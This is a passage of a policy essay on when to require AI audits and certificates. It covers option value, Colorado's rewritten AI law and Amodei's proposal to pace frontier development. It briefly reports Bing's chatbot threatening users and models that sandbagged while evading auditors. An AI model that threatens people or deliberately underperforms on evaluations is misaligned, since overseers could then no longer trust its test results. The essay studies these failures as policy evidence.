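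The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more exact argument for delay in 1974. They showed that when a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming, there is value in keeping the choice open. They were writing about the development of natural areas. A government that holds off on flooding a valley for a dam can still do it next year, but it cannot undo the flooding, so it can be right to wait even if the dam looks slightly better on average today. By the same reasoning, the harder a certification scheme would be to reverse, the stronger the case for waiting.

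A poor scheme can also do more harm than no scheme, since people may trust a certificate and stop checking for themselves. Surgeons had less reason to question PIP's breast implants because the company's quality system was certified. Auditors of language models can't reliably find hidden faults, so a certificate that seems to rule them out would give false assurance even if everyone involved was honest.

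The costs of certification also favour large companies. A $500,000 audit, the middle of the range Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level, would cost a company with $5 billion in sales 0.01% of its yearly revenue and a start-up with $2 million in sales 25%. If the start-up released six versions a year and each needed an audit, the audits would cost more than its revenue. Customers might then have fewer, larger suppliers, which would have the most influence over the next version of the standard.

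A simple calculation can compare these considerations. Suppose a government could require certificates for hiring tools now or in two years. A sound standard would prevent £10 million of harm a year, or £20 million over the two years. The chance that a standard is badly wrong and prevents no harm is 40% if it is written now and 10% if it is written in two years. A wrong standard costs £60 million, including companies' wasted spending, the work of replacing it and the harm from misleading certificates.

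Starting now prevents £12 million of harm on average (60% of £20 million). It also adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a £60 million mistake, which costs £18 million on average. The government should wait. In general, it should start now only if

(1 − q) × H > (q − r) × C

where H is the harm a sound standard would prevent during the wait, q is the chance that a standard written now is wrong, r is the chance that a later one is wrong, and C is the cost of a wrong standard.

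The figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the government runs a small trial that expires after two years, a mistake might cost £25 million instead of £60 million. The extra risk then costs only £7.5 million, so starting is better. Starting is also better if two years of waiting would reduce the chance of error only to 30%, because the extra risk then costs £6 million. Supporters of delay therefore need to explain what, besides the passage of time, will make the chance of error after waiting (r) much lower than the chance of error now (q).

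### What waiting does not teach

Much of what people know about auditing AI came from doing it. New York's rules gave a precise formula for impact ratios, yet auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with. Participants in Singapore's pilot learned that they had to check their grading models against human judgement. Two more years of committee discussion might not have revealed either problem. Delay can also lead to a loss of experience, as may have happened when notified bodies for medical devices cut staff.

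Arrow and Fisher's argument can also support starting early. A government can withdraw a certificate or let it expire, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. If the harm is harder to reverse than the rule, the value of keeping options open is a reason to adopt the rule. For the CV tool, it is less clear which is harder to reverse. An applicant who loses a job to a faulty ranking will rarely get it back, but a poor standard for hiring tools could also last for years.

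Waiting also does little to reveal harm that nobody is looking for. If companies don't have to test their hiring tools, a government that waits two years for evidence of discrimination may find little and conclude there is no problem.

### The demand for evidence first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) develops this last point into a case against requiring strong evidence before any regulation. The paper responds to calls for restraint. California governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, arguing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors had argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal policy".

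Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also neglect some harms because they are harder to measure. And a clean record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded. Casper and colleagues also compare the debate with those over tobacco and climate change, where industries called for more research to delay regulation. They point out that the article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies.

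Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. One of their 15 suggested rules would make developers commission an independent risk assessment and have the assessor report its access, methods and findings. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required this in February 2025, and only China, the EU and South Korea partly required it.

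Defenders of a high standard of evidence can reasonably reply that Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. The two sides therefore disagree less than the slogans suggest. Some process rules are also expensive. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering large models practically negligible, but an outside audit costs much more than registration. Process rules can also produce bad evidence, as happened in New York when some auditors tested random scores. The point about vested interests applies to both sides, because auditors would profit from an early mandate.

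The distinction between process and substantive rules still helps in deciding when to legislate. A law that requires a company to commission an outside assessment and publish it is a process rule. A law that forbids sales without a certificate is substantive, because the standard determines which products can be sold. Weak evidence is a good reason to delay requiring certificates, but a poor reason to delay requiring published assessments, as long as the assessors report what they could not check.

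### Designs for products that change quickly

A developer and auditor can agree in advance to hold a full audit only after a new underlying model, a serious incident, a new kind of use or a large jump on an agreed set of tests. Smaller updates get a brief check. If large improvements come every 3.5 months, as Tunguz found, and a focused review takes one month, a finished review of the latest large improvement would be available 71% of the time. The weak point, as under Common Criteria, is that a developer has a reason to call a large change minor.

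With expiry conditions, by contrast, the certificate lapses unless someone renews it. The CV firm's certificate might last until 30 June, until its supplier replaces the language model, or until the women's shortlisting rate falls below 80% of the men's in any month, whichever comes first. Expiry conditions are better than the version-bound certificates for security products, which stay on official lists after the product has changed, but only if customers can see when a condition has been met. The firm would have to report this, or the certifier would need direct access to the data.

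Continuous monitoring gives the auditor access to the live product. The auditor's software could run a fixed set of tests on it every week and alert a person when a result changes. Brundage and colleagues favour this approach, but testing this often produces many false alarms. If the software checks 20 measures a week, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the auditor will have to investigate about ten a year. Monitoring also has the usual weaknesses of a fixed test.

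An auditor can instead examine the developer's procedures, on the assumption that they change more slowly than its models. This works for an ordinary software company with a stable testing process, but less well for the leading AI developers, whose procedures also change quickly. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, began to move more than 100 others, paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted a new rule on using models for research. A summer audit of its procedures would already be partly out of date.

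These designs can work together. Auditors could review procedures yearly and return after a large change, while automatic systems monitor live products. Products with one narrow purpose could also use advance change plans. This combination makes speed a weaker argument for delay, but testing faster or more often does not help with faults that nobody knows how to find.

### Colorado's delays

Colorado postponed its AI law once and then replaced it before it took effect, so it offers a test of whether waiting leads to better rules. Governor Jared Polis signed the original act in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or health care. Companies would have owed a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those using the systems would also have had to run risk-management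 programmes and complete yearly impact assessments, which they could do themselves. Colorado's experience is therefore evidence about delaying AI rules in general, and only indirectly about outside audits.

Polis had doubts from the start and asked legislators to revise the law before it took effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session and agreed only to postpone the law in a special session. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that on 28 August 2025 Polis signed the delay, which moved the effective date to 30 June 2026, and that he worried about costs for businesses and for state and local government. Lawyers quoted by HR Dive (2025) saw the delay as another chance to amend the law.

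Legislators, the governor's office and the attorney general's office then formed a working group with others. Meanwhile, Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) reports, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the law, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, which CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described as having broad bipartisan support. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original date.

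| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in important decisions | Those that "materially influence" such decisions |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Required | Not required |
| Detailed rules from the attorney general | Optional | Mandatory |
| Liability | Each company could owe the full damages | Shared according to fault, with limits for developers |

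The comparison draws mainly on Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that companies must still disclose their use of these systems and keep records, and that the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

The delay brought some improvements. The new law has wider political support and makes it clearer when a developer is liable for a customer's misuse. The attorney general must also write detailed rules, which should tell companies what the law's general terms mean. But the delay had not given companies settled requirements. Soon after the signing, LawFuel pointed out that enforcement depended on those rules, that the court's order still affected the attorney general's work, and that the federal government might yet override the law.

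It also produced little evidence about AI. No company had to complete an impact assessment under the old law, so legislators removed the requirement without seeing whether it worked. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government and Polis. The lawsuit and complaints about cost added to the pressure. These may be good reasons to rewrite a law, but they are not the kind of information that makes waiting valuable in Arrow and Fisher's argument. Legislators could have kept the impact assessments for a year, without penalties for poor results, and then decided whether the assessments were worth the cost.

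Whether the new law is better depends partly on what one wanted from the old one. A small company that uses software to screen tenants has less paperwork. A tenant may learn that software influenced a decision, but the company no longer has to check for discrimination in advance. The EU's postponement is easier to defend as useful waiting, because a committee is using the time to write standards that the law needs. However, the delay doesn't give governments any more practice in enforcing them.

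### Slowing development instead

People debating whether to wait usually take the speed of AI development as given, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes slowing it so that safety work and outside assessment can keep up. He opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

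Amodei wants a US law based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test each model, and the government could block its release or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days. Finally, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

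The waiting period would lengthen V in the formula for audit lag. Suppose a developer needs two months to build each model with the help of the previous one, and cannot begin until the waiting period ends. A new version would then appear every four to five months instead of every two, and a three-month audit would cover the current version 25% to 40% of the time instead of never. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, but in this example it would extend the gap between versions only to about two and a half months, still shorter than the audit.

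Mandatory testing could do more for auditors than the waiting period. If a company could not release a model until the testers had finished, every released model would have a completed test, even if new models followed quickly. The company would also have a reason to answer the testers' questions promptly. But it would have an equally strong reason to press for a short and easy test, so much would depend on whether the government chose the testers and reviewed their work. More time would not help with every problem, since the auditors who failed to identify sandbagging models had already spent 240 person-hours on them.

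David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This second criticism seems misplaced, because Parekh reports that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would face the same tests and waiting periods with much less money, and Anthropic would have helped to design them. A public fund could pay for the tests, as a central fund did in Gujarat, but a start-up would still lose time.

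Exempting smaller companies has a drawback too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A threshold based only on capability could leave these models unexamined.

Others doubt that Amodei's company can be trusted to lead the effort. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei had not been concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also objected that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no government penalties behind it. The November plan partly answers the second objection by giving the government power to block models. Anthropic has also given up some time by postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely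 more than a few months apart.

International competition may be the most difficult constraint. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. A 60- to 90-day wait that delayed each of two generations of models by its full length would use up four to six months of that lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would address this by combining the law with stricter export controls on chips and better protection of American models.

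The plan is still an outline. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have promised to prioritize AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law.
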